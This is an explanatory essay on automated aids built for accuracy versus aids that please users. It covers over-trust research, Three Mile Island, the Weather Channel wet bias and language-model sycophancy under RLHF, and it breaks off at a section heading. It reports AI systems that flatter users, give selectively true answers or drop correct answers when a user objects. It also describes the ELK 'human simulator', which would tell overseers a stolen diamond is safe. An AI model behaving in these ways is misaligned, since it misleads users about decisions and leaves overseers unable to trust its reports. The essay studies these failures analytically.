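# Automated aids built for accuracy and aids that please the user: how they differ and what that does to over-trust

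## Automated aids, trust and reliance

An automated aid is a device or program that gives a person information or advice for a decision that the person still makes. Examples include terrain warnings in aircraft, satellite navigators, programs that mark suspicious patches on X-rays, and chatbots when people ask them for advice. All of these aids are sometimes wrong, so their users have to decide how much weight to give them. Since the early 1980s, psychologists and engineers have studied what happens when people give an aid too much weight, mostly using aids built to be accurate. Conversational AI systems, which millions of people now consult, have a known tendency to agree with their users.

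Two invented cases show why that might matter. A pilot descending through cloud at night believes that her aircraft is well clear of the hills. A terrain warning sounds, with an instruction to climb. She sees nothing else alarming on the panel, and she has a few seconds to decide whether to trust the warning or her own sense of where she is.

In the other case, a man has more or less decided to put his savings into a café. He tells a chatbot his plan, says he feels good about it, and asks for its opinion. The chatbot replies that the plan is well thought out and the location is promising, but doesn't mention that the rent is more than the café is likely to earn. He signs the lease the next morning.

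Some of the research on people like the pilot must also apply to people like the man with the café, since both rely on a machine's output that they cannot fully check. But the terrain warning would have sounded whatever the pilot believed, whereas the chatbot might have replied quite differently if the man had written that he was having doubts.

### Trust and reliance

Research on trust in machines usually starts from a review, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Earlier writers had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky position itself. Lee and See separated these meanings using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions,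 and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude, while reliance, which means acting on the aid's output, is a behaviour at the end of the chain.

Several factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator (in human factors, a person who runs equipment) may trust an autopilot but still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also matter. An overworked operator may follow a device that he does not trust much. So an observer cannot conclude that someone trusted an aid just because they followed its advice. The inference is even weaker in the café example, because the man was leaning towards signing before he opened the chatbot.

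Lee and See also say that people base their trust on an aid's performance (its record of doing the job), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). When people judge another person's purpose, they consider, among other things, whether that person has a motive to lie. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that people tend to assume from the outset that a machine's designers meant well, even when developers built the system for selfish ends. The pilot has good reason to assume that somebody designed the warning to keep aircraft off hillsides. The man with the café may well assume something similar about his chatbot, and he has no record of its performance on cafés to check that assumption against.

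### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in an aid and what the aid can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the aid's capabilities and distrust when trust falls short of them. People can overtrust, distrust or appropriately trust the same aid.

Suppose a program checks suitcases for a forbidden object and judges 80 out of every 100 correctly. Anna expects it to get 95 right, Ben 80 and Carla 60. All three know how accurate their own eyes are, and each always follows whichever source they think is better. The table shows how many suitcases out of 100 each person gets right if their own eyes are right 70 times in 100, and if they are right 90 times.

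| Operator | Expects the program to be right | Trust | Correct, if own eyes score 70 | Correct, if own eyes score 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95 | too high | 80 | 80 |
| Ben | 80 | calibrated | 80 | 90 |
| Carla | 60 | too low | 70 | 90 |

Anna's over-trust does no harm as long as the program is more accurate than she is. When she is more accurate, relying on it makes her misjudge ten more suitcases in every hundred. Carla's distrust does harm when the program is the more accurate of the two and she ignores it. A badly calibrated attitude therefore does not always lead to a bad decision, which is one reason to use separate words for the attitude and the behaviour.

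The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) review of research on how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or under-using it. A third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on the people left working beside it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, ties misuse and disuse to a standard of rational choice. People misuse an aid when they rely on it but would have done better to ignore it, and they disuse it when they ignore it but would have done better to rely on it. By this standard, sharp-eyed Anna misuses the program, and Carla disuses it when her eyes are poor.

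Both failures have happened in practice. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which designers often cause by forgetting how rare the danger is. Suppose one flight in 1,000 comes dangerously close to the ground, and a warning system catches every such flight but also goes off on one safe flight in 100. Over 1,000 flights it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those warnings will be false. The system is right on 99% of flights, and a pilot who hears no alarm can rely on it. A pilot who hears one should still climb, even though the alarm is probably false.

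A single overall level of trust, even a correct one, can be a poor guide to when to rely on an aid. Lee and See add two measures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with what the aid can do, and specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Chatbot users need a high degree of both. A chatbot may be excellent at correcting the grammar of a business plan and bad at pointing out that the business will fail, but it does both in the same fluent prose.

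Researchers use four more terms for forms of over-trust. Automation bias is favouring an aid's output over contrary information or over one's own correct judgement; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice. A pilot who hits a hill because no warning sounded has made an omission error. The man with the café arguably made both errors, since he overlooked the rent that the reply left out and acted on its endorsement.

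Automation bias describes his case less well. By definition, it involves an aid that conflicts with the evidence or with the person's own judgement. The evidence about the rent did conflict with the aid, but he had no contrary judgement of his own to give up.

### Two lines of research

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, took up these problems as computers moved into control rooms and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about industrial process plants, shaped much of this research. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers see operators as unreliable and so automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks and the job of watching the machine.

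Bainbridge pointed to vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers can make them keep a log, but an operator can copy readings into it without taking them in. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in the operators' position. The plant has a computer because it does the job better than they do, yet they are supposed to judge whether it is doing the job properly. They cannot follow its calculations in real time, so at best they can judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear whether their judgement of those decisions is reliable.

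On this account, over-trust results from an aid's success. Bainbridge concluded that the best automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Later researchers studied the problem in the laboratory, typically with tasks where the experimenter knew the right answer. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each, and roughly half of the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. A "contrast detector" then displayed the word "present" or "absent", and the students gave their own answer. The experimenters had fixed the detector's accuracy at 60%, 75% or 90%. They measured misuse as the students' error rate on photographs the detector got wrong, and disuse as their error rate on those it got right. The experiment was designed to study only how students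 responded to the detector, whose output did not depend on what they thought.

Research on sycophancy in language models began about two decades later. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to fit its answers to the user's views or self-image at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces its measurement to Ethan Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 generated test questions automatically and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, then tested five AI assistants trained partly on human ratings and found sycophancy in all of them. They suspected that the ratings were part of the cause. The ratings are probably not the only cause, since Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language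 Models*, found that models already defer to claims in a prompt before any such training.

These studies measure the model's behavior. One common score, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls regressive sycophancy, is the rate at which a model drops a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objects. In another test from the same work, the prompt describes a user's background and core beliefs and then asks which of two stances the model supports; siding with the user's beliefs counts as sycophantic. A third test has no right answer. Another language model reads the first model's advice and scores whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's premise without challenge. The word "sycophancy" thus covers fairly different behaviors, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes how much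 the measures vary from study to study.

None of these tests requires human participants. Naveed and Fain (2026) observe in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that researchers have mostly studied sycophancy through benchmarks of models, and know less about how users respond to it. Human-factors researchers, by contrast, had a great deal of data on people, but the aid they studied was little more than a dial.

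That difference probably explains much of why the two groups seldom met. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work on over-reliance focused mainly on fields with clear standards of correctness, such as medicine and programming, whereas people also ask language models about life choices and ethical questions. The theory had a similar limit. Lucas and colleagues note that Lee and See designed their model for machinery with few social features, such as robotic arms on an assembly line, and they quote a later criticism that the approach "neglects relational aspects of increasingly capable automation". The criticism is fair, but Lee and See did report in 2004 that people more readily accept software whose manner resembles their own. Dominant users like a program that phrases its advice as "You should definitely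 do this", while submissive users prefer a "perhaps". Readers could already have asked what would happen if manufacturers designed software to match its users in this way.

The two lines of research have recently begun to overlap. Ibrahim and colleagues list sycophancy among the features of language models that can contribute to over-reliance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used an established questionnaire to measure trust in a flattering model, scoring trust in its competence and trust in its integrity separately.

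Applying the older behavioural measures to aids that please the user will take more care. In the soldier-spotting task, suppose the program simply displayed whatever answer the student was already inclined to give. If she is right about 70 photographs in 100, the program is wrong about exactly the 30 that she gets wrong. Her error rate when the aid is wrong is then 100%, the worst possible score for misuse, and her error rate when the aid is right is zero, which means no disuse. She would get the same two scores if she had never looked at the program's output. The measure works for the contrast detector because the detector's mistakes are independent of hers. With an aid that echoes its user, an experimenter would have to find out what she would have done without it, such as whether she would have taken a second look or felt less sure of her answer.

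## Reporting the state of the world and matching the user's wishes

Suppose the student in the soldier-spotting task could replace the program that repeats her answers with one that analyses each photograph. Both programs are right about 70 times in 100, so a buyer who compared their accuracy would see no difference, but only the one that analyses the photographs can help her.

The important difference between the two programs is what their answers depend on. Counting how often each one agrees with the student would not tell us much about this either. If the student and the photograph-analysing program make their mistakes independently, both will be right on about 49 of 100 photographs and both wrong on about 9, so they will agree on about 58 without either influencing the other.

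### A definition and a test

Let S be the true state of the world, such as whether the photograph contains a soldier or whether the café can pay its rent. Let E be the evidence that reaches the aid, U what the user believes or wants to be true, and A the aid's output. An accurate report varies with S, by way of E. As long as S and E stay the same, it does not vary with U. In the notation of probability:

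P(A | S, E, U) = P(A | S, E)

In words, someone who already knows the facts and the aid's evidence could not predict the output any better by learning what the user hopes. A pleasing report varies with U while S and E stay the same, and it moves towards U. (A program that contradicted everybody would depend on U as well, but few people would enjoy it.)

A tester can apply this definition by changing only the user's stated view and checking whether the answer changes. For the café, the tester would write two messages with the same plan, figures and question. In one the man adds that he feels good about the café, and in the other that he is having doubts. Chatbots can answer identical messages differently, so the tester has to send each version many times, in a new conversation each time, and compare how often each answer appears. A third version with no stated view shows which way the answers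 moved. Suppose the tester runs 50 conversations per version, and the chatbot warns about the rent 44 times when the man has doubts, 40 times when he gives no view and 12 times when he feels good. The chatbot can evidently detect the problem, but his optimism makes it give the warning less often.

A user's opinion can itself be evidence, which complicates the comparison. If the man has run cafés for twenty years, his confidence should count for something. Say the figures alone give the café a 30% chance of surviving, and he judges such cases correctly 60% of the time, whether they survive or fail. By Bayes' rule, his optimism should raise the estimate to about 39% and his pessimism should lower it to about 22%. An aid that moves between those two numbers is using his knowledge properly, but one that swings from "likely to fail" to "likely to succeed" is giving his opinion too much weight.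 A first-time owner's good feeling should barely change the estimate, so testers can avoid most of this difficulty by making the user a novice in every version.

An aid can pass the changed-view test and still be useless. The table shows how three imaginary aids would answer when the man asks whether to sign the lease.

| Aid | Affordable rent, hopeful user | Affordable rent, doubtful user | Ruinous rent, hopeful user | Ruinous rent, doubtful user |
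|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports accurately | Sign | Sign | Don't sign | Don't sign |
| Echoes the user | Sign | Don't sign | Sign | Don't sign |
| Praises every plan | Sign | Sign | Sign | Sign |

The changed-view test misses an aid that praises every plan, because the aid gives the same answer whatever view the user states. A developer might have chosen constant praise because most people who ask about their own plan hope to hear that it is good. To catch this aid, a tester has to keep the user's view the same and change a fact about the plan, such as the rent.

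### Three senses of "designed to"

Critics say companies design chatbots to please users, and the companies reply that they designed them to help. Both can be right, because "designed to" can refer to what the designers intended, the quantity they optimised, or how the finished product behaves.

An accuracy-optimised aid is one that people build, tune or select so that its output matches the true state of the world. An approval-optimised aid is one that people build, train or select so that its users like it, rate it highly or keep using it. Selection alone can make an aid approval-optimised, even if nobody changes the program. Suppose a hospital tries three programs for reading X-rays, all of which their developers tuned for accuracy, and buys the one its radiologists like best. If they like it because it seldom contradicts them, the hospital has unintentionally optimised for approval.

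What a developer intends an aid to do, what the aid is optimised for and how it behaves can all differ. A developer who sincerely wants a chatbot to give honest advice may train it on users' ratings and end up with one that flatters them. A company that cares only about keeping its customers happy may optimise its satellite navigator for their approval and end up with an accurate one, because every driver can check the predicted arrival time at the end of the journey.

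The evidence for each sense is different too. One needs memos or testimony to establish an intention. The optimised quantity should be visible in the training objective, or in the score that decided which version the company released. Tests like the one with the café reveal behaviour, and an outsider can run them without knowing the intention or the optimised quantity. A failed changed-view test therefore does not show that anyone planned the result.

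### Error, courtesy and persuasion

Agreement with the user is a poor sign that an aid is built to please, as the 58 photographs show, and so is error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a language model's reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has given a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a flattering self-description; the model has shifted towards that cue; and the shift has made the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a correction or overstating certainty.

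Under this rule, several kinds of reply that look like pleasing the user do not count as such. A terrain warning system that stays silent because its map lacks a new radio mast has made an error, but it would also have stayed silent for a pilot who was worried about masts. A chatbot that endorses a café because the rent is low and the location is good has good reason to agree, provided it would have told a doubter the same thing. It should change its answer if the user returns with a signed letter from the landlord halving the rent, but not if he only asks "Are you sure?", which adds no information about the café.

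Politeness alone is also harmless. "What an exciting idea, but the rent is more than you are likely to earn" is warmer than its second half alone but gives the same information. The A in the definition therefore has to mean the content of a reply, including how confident it is, and not its tone. The distinction is less clear when a model softens bad news so much that the reader misses it. Li and colleagues note that hedging and validation can replace a correction, and a remark that the rent "may be worth another look" could easily do that.

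Fitting advice to someone's goals is different from telling them what they hope is true, though the two can look alike because the advice changes with the person in both cases. A financial program should recommend different investments to a woman who needs her money next year and to one who needs it in thirty years. The man with the café has the goal of earning a living without losing his savings, and he hopes that the café will let him do it. An adviser who serves that kind of goal will sometimes have to tell people that what they hope is unlikely.

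Persuasion is a different fault. Suppose a property company sets up a chatbot to fill its empty shops. The chatbot tells both hopeful and doubtful customers to sign a lease, so its answers match the bottom row of the table and don't depend on the rent or the customer's view. It may well vary its arguments, reassuring the doubtful customer and congratulating the hopeful one, but its advice stays the same. An aid can combine the two faults by agreeing with a customer about everything else to win the trust it needs for the sale.

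To apply the third condition of Li and colleagues' rule, somebody has to judge whether the reply got worse, which requires some idea of what a good reply would have contained. The evidence that people can do this consistently is still thin, since it comes from a 48-item pilot that its authors call preliminary. The changed-view test avoids this problem because it only requires a comparison of two answers. However, it also requires access to the aid and many repetitions, while the rule can be applied to a single past conversation.

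### Selective truth

An aid can please the user without stating anything false. Suppose the café's rent is £4,000 a month and the man will have about £3,000 a month left to pay it. When he writes hopefully, the chatbot replies that the street is busy, the nearest competitor is ten minutes away and an office block is opening next door. When he writes doubtfully, it mentions the £1,000 shortfall and says that two cafés on the street closed last year. Every statement in both replies is true, so a fact-checker would find no errors in either.

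In selective truth, each statement is correct, but the aid gives only those that support what the user already thinks. The changed-view test still detects this if the tester compares which facts each reply contains as well as whether they are true. Li and colleagues also cover it by counting the loss of relevant alternatives as one way a reply can get worse.

Any short answer leaves things out, so omission alone proves little. A good adviser with room for one fact would tell both the hopeful man and the doubtful one about the shortfall, because it decides the matter. If the hopeful man knew that his chatbot passed on only good news, he could suspect that it had left something out. But he can't tell that from a single reply, and the more true facts the reply contains, the more thorough it looks.

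A related form involves hardly any facts. If the man asks which coffee machine to buy for the café he is about to open, a model can compare machines accurately and never mention that he should not open the café. Li and colleagues call this premise endorsement, in which the model builds on an assumption it should have examined. It is easy to overlook because the model answered the question about the machine well.

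### Agreeing with a claim and affirming the person

Most early tests of sycophancy used checkable claims. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* gives the example of a user who says that Nice is the capital of France, which the model either accepts or doesn't. The same paper introduced the term "social sycophancy" for a model's broader tendency to affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image. The models the researchers tested affirmed users' actions considerably more often than other people did.

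Affirming a person can require contradicting them. When someone writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies that they did nothing wrong and that their actions make sense, it rejects the belief they stated but satisfies a wish they didn't state. The U in the definition therefore includes both what the user believes and what the user wants, which conflict in this case.

The changed-view test can therefore miss social sycophancy. If the user writes "I think I was right" instead, the model will presumably agree, so both versions get the same comforting verdict. A tester also can't easily change the facts and look for a different answer, because there may be no agreed truth about who behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers compared the models with human judgements, including verdicts from a large online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the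 wrong. They acknowledge that their human responses probably reflect American norms and don't present those responses as the ideal answer.

A tester could avoid choosing a moral standard by presenting the same dispute from both sides. Suppose two flatmates have quarrelled over an unpaid bill. The tester writes an account from each side and asks the model, in separate conversations, whether the writer was right. The tester has to keep the facts the same in both accounts, since real people leave out different things. If the model tells each flatmate that they were entirely right and the other was to blame, at least one of them has received a pleasing answer rather than an accurate one. The tester can conclude this without deciding who should have paid.

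A model can also affirm a user's view implicitly. A user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" and receives a list of practical suggestions can reasonably infer that the model found no fault with X. The researchers excluded such replies from their main count to keep their estimate conservative, and report that including them did not change the overall result.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

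On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve failed to close when the pressure fell, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the light and disregarded other signs, and the leak continued for more than two hours. They also cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100, because they thought the system was too full. The Commission concluded that without this cut the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

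The light was an aid built for accuracy, but its measurement was badly chosen. It tracked the command sent to the valve, which usually matches the valve's position but did not that morning. The light would have stayed the same even if every operator in the room had been convinced that the valve was open.

Still, the light had something in common with a pleasing aid, because it showed a command, which expresses what somebody wants to happen. If an operator had tried to close the stuck valve by hand, the light would have shown the operator's own instruction. The operators needed evidence from the valve itself.

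US regulators drew the same conclusion. The action plan that followed the accident called on plants to show the position of their relief and safety valves in the control room, and the regulator made this a requirement, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, *Task II.D*. A plant could meet it with a reliable reading of the flow through the valve or a reliable direct reading of the valve's position. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, evaluated detecting the flow with microphone-like sensors attached to the outside of the valve or the nearby pipes. Escaping steam is much louder than the background noise around a closed valve, whatever signal the control system has sent.

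The operators' mistake was partly that they read the light as a report on the valve, when it was a correct report of the command. An aid can only be accurate about something in particular, and the designer and the user may have different things in mind.

### Signal bars and rain forecasts

In the summer of 2010, owners of the new iPhone 4 complained that they lost several bars of signal when they held it in a certain way. Apple (2010) replied in an open letter that gripping almost any phone weakens its reception, but that it had also discovered its formula for converting signal strength into bars was "totally wrong". The phone often displayed two more bars than it should have, such as four instead of two. People in areas with weak reception therefore saw four or five bars, and the number dropped sharply when they covered the antenna. The error went back to the first iPhone.

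AppleInsider's *Apple says iPhone 4 calculates bars wrong, software fix forthcoming* reports that the phone showed five bars for any signal between −51 and −91 decibels, then dropped from four bars to one between −91 and −113. Because decibels are logarithmic, a signal at the bottom of the five-bar range had one ten-thousandth the power of one at the top.

An owner's hopes had no effect on the bars, since the same signal produced the same number for everyone. Yet the error suited both customers and Apple, which raises the question of whether it was intentional. Apple's letter called it a mistake, but the letter is weak evidence because Apple wrote it while accused of selling a faulty antenna, and a faulty formula was a less embarrassing explanation. However, the generous formula also made the drops look more dramatic. The direction of an error is not enough to show why somebody made it, and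 on the public evidence, the bars count as an error in an aid built for accuracy that happened to be flattering. Apple replaced the formula with one recommended by the phone network AT&T, and in the same update made the three shortest bars a little taller so that they would be easier to see.

The intention behind rain forecasts on American television is harder to judge, but the data are much better. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts from the Weather Channel's website, for 42 places over 14 months, with the rain that fell. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, which it did 4,930 times, it rained 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time. This tendency to overstate the chance of rain is known as the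 wet bias. It was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 in the colder months. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

Bickel and Kim suspected the forecasters' software. The meteorologists set the probabilities indirectly. They changed a verbal description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and an algorithm then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The software counted anything up to 29% as dry and seemed to treat all dry probabilities, such as 5% and 20%, as nearly equivalent.

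Four years later, the statistician Nate Silver gave a commercial explanation in a magazine article quoted by Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, and Sharp (2012), in *Tut tut tut looks like rain*. Silver wrote that viewers forgive a forecaster when predicted rain fails to arrive but are angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. He quoted Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, as saying that if the forecasts had no such bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". Rose was also the meteorologist and software designer who had explained the forecasting process to Bickel and Kim.

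The figures fit both explanations. The wet bias appears at low forecast chances of rain, where the software was crude, but those are also the forecasts that lead people to go out without an umbrella. The bias was worst in the warm months, when isolated thunderstorms occur and people plan picnics. Both explanations can be true if a crude tool produced the bias and the company had little reason to remove it. Rose's remark makes it hard to see the bias as purely accidental, so it probably counts at least partly as an attempt to please the user.

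The site's avoidance of 50% is similarly ambiguous. Of 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, 95 gave a 50% chance of rain and 4,082 gave 60%. Silver attributed this to a fear of seeming wishy-washy, but Bickel and Kim point out that human forecasters rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, later attributed the pattern to the company's "forecasting policies and tools", a phrase that covers both explanations.

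If the wet bias pleases people, it does so indirectly. People planning a picnic want to hear that it will stay dry, and the biased forecast makes rain sound more likely. They are pleased afterwards, when the sun shines and nobody blames the forecaster. Wanting good news is different from wanting to feel satisfied with the aid once the outcome is known, and a designer who aims for approval has to choose which wish to serve. The changed-view test would not detect whether the forecast serves either wish here, because everyone in a given town sees the same forecast. The relevant U is what viewers as a group tend to resent.

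Getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing, but people can allow for that themselves without the forecaster overstating the chance of rain. If getting wet is ten times as bad as carrying the umbrella, it makes sense to take one whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. On a day when the true chance is 5.5%, a viewer who follows this rule will leave the umbrella at home if the forecast is accurate, but carry it if the forecast says 20%. The forecaster has already added a margin for caution, and the viewer, who doesn't know this, adds another.

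### Eliciting latent knowledge

The last case is a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on making advanced AI systems safe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor inside the system calculates what the security camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos. Many of the actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them could tamper with the camera so that the video shows a diamond on its pedestal after a thief has taken the real one.

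To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. So the developers add a second component, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly when people cannot tell.

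Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the diamond into terms a person can understand. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. After a theft that the camera does not show, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. As long as the people who provide the training answers are right, both reporters match them every time, so the training score does not favour the honest one. If the people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

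The developers in this story wanted an honest reporter but trained it to agree with human judgements, and how it will behave on the hard cases remains open. The human simulator meets the definition of a pleasing aid because its answer depends on what a person would believe. If the developers had trained it on the judgements of sharper observers, who would notice a slight flicker in the doctored video, it might have given a different answer about the same theft. But it would still report the loss if the video showed an empty pedestal, however badly the owner wanted the diamond to be there. It can also match a belief the owner has not yet formed, so it need not respond to anything the owner says. An owner who typed "I'm sure it has gone" might get the same reassurance as one who typed nothing.

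This thought experiment does not estimate how often trained systems turn into human simulators. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. They deliberately look for cases in which a method could fail, using a simplified picture of how the predictor works. They worry that developers would have no ordinary way to notice if training had produced a human simulator, because the two reporters differ only where people cannot check the answer.

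Changing the facts would in principle separate the human simulator from the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposed strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical camera images. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator can tell them apart. But marking the answers requires knowing which vault is empty, and the owner cannot find that out from the video.

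## How an aid comes to please its user

Developers of alarms and diagnostic programs can usually collect cases where the correct answer is already known. Developers of chatbots often lack such cases, so they ask people which replies they like.

### Scoring an alarm against outcomes

Suppose a company is building a program that marks suspicious patches on X-rays. It gathers 1,000 old X-rays from patients whose doctors followed them for years afterwards. Of these patients, 20 turned out to have cancer. The program gives every X-ray a suspicion score between 0 and 100, and the company has to choose the score at which the program flags an X-ray.

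| Flag at or above | Cancers caught | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 | 1 | 196 |
| 50 | 17 | 3 | 49 |
| 70 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

To choose a threshold, the company has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one missed cancer is as bad as 40 false alarms, the errors at the three thresholds are as bad as 236, 169 and 330 false alarms, so the company should choose 50. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the totals are 296, 349 and 810, and it should choose 30. In both cases the company compares the program's flags with what happened to the patients, and does not use what a radiologist believed about them.

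The company could instead let radiologists try all three settings and keep their favourite. They would see false alarms every day but learn of most missed cancers years later, if at all. They might well choose the threshold of 70, which produces 22 flags per thousand X-rays instead of 66 or 215 but misses eight cancers in twenty.

### Scoring a chatbot by preference

A question like "What do you think of my business plan?" has no recorded right answer to train on, so developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a vast amount of writing, then trains it to imitate good sample replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the preference model (or reward model), to predict their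 choices. Finally, the chatbot writes many replies, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process mathematically. Their main example is a preference model that uses the common Bradley–Terry formula:

P(reply A preferred to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

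Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two replies to the same message. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 0.2 for A predicts that raters will choose it about 55% of the time.

Suppose some users state a mistaken belief, and raters compare equally well-written replies that either agree with it or correct it. If the raters choose the agreeing reply 55 times in 100, the preference model will score agreement about 0.2 above correction. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues study, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. β sets how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model.

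If the chatbot agreed with these users 30% of the time before RLHF, it will agree 34% of the time afterwards with β at 1, 54% with β at 5 and 76% with β at 10. With β at 10, raters who favoured agreement just 55% of the time have therefore raised the chatbot's agreement by 46 points. Had they favoured correction 55% of the time instead, the same training would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%. Training pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring response rather than towards the raters' 55% split, and only the penalty for straying from the original model limits the change.

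The argument that RLHF produces pleasing aids has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who rate replies cannot check all of them.
2. Other things being equal, they somewhat prefer replies that agree with the user.
3. Training amplifies whatever the ratings reward.
4. So a model's replies drift towards the user's view, and drift furthest where checking is hardest.

### What raters can check and what they reward

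The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023 were easy to sway, though they are now long out of date. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2. The researchers then examined the ratings for a cause.

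The researchers tested how well raters could check replies, using 266 misconceptions sorted into eight levels of difficulty. Crowdworkers without internet access compared a reply that corrected the misconception and explained why with one that convincingly agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, and on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. It favoured agreement over an unexplained correction 95% of the time, though some of that may have been a preference for explanations. The test was deliberately severe, since each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, but the first premise still looks safe.

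The second premise has weaker support. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's published ratings and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. They used the labels to predict which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

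In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta examined the same dataset and two others, and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote between two models' replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects annotators' choices in five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable, since the gap was often large when the user was right. The datasets differed most on unjustified moral or interpersonal claims, where the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable reply in Chatbot Arena but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment.

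An aid's tendency to agree depends on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge. The Meta researchers point out that even reasonable ratings can do damage. If most users in a dataset are right, a model may learn that agreement earns a high score and then also agree with users who are wrong.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the lean toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies. A rater who shares the misconception in the message will naturally think the correction is wrong. The three datasets differ in too many other ways to settle whether the conjecture is right.

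### Whether training amplifies agreement

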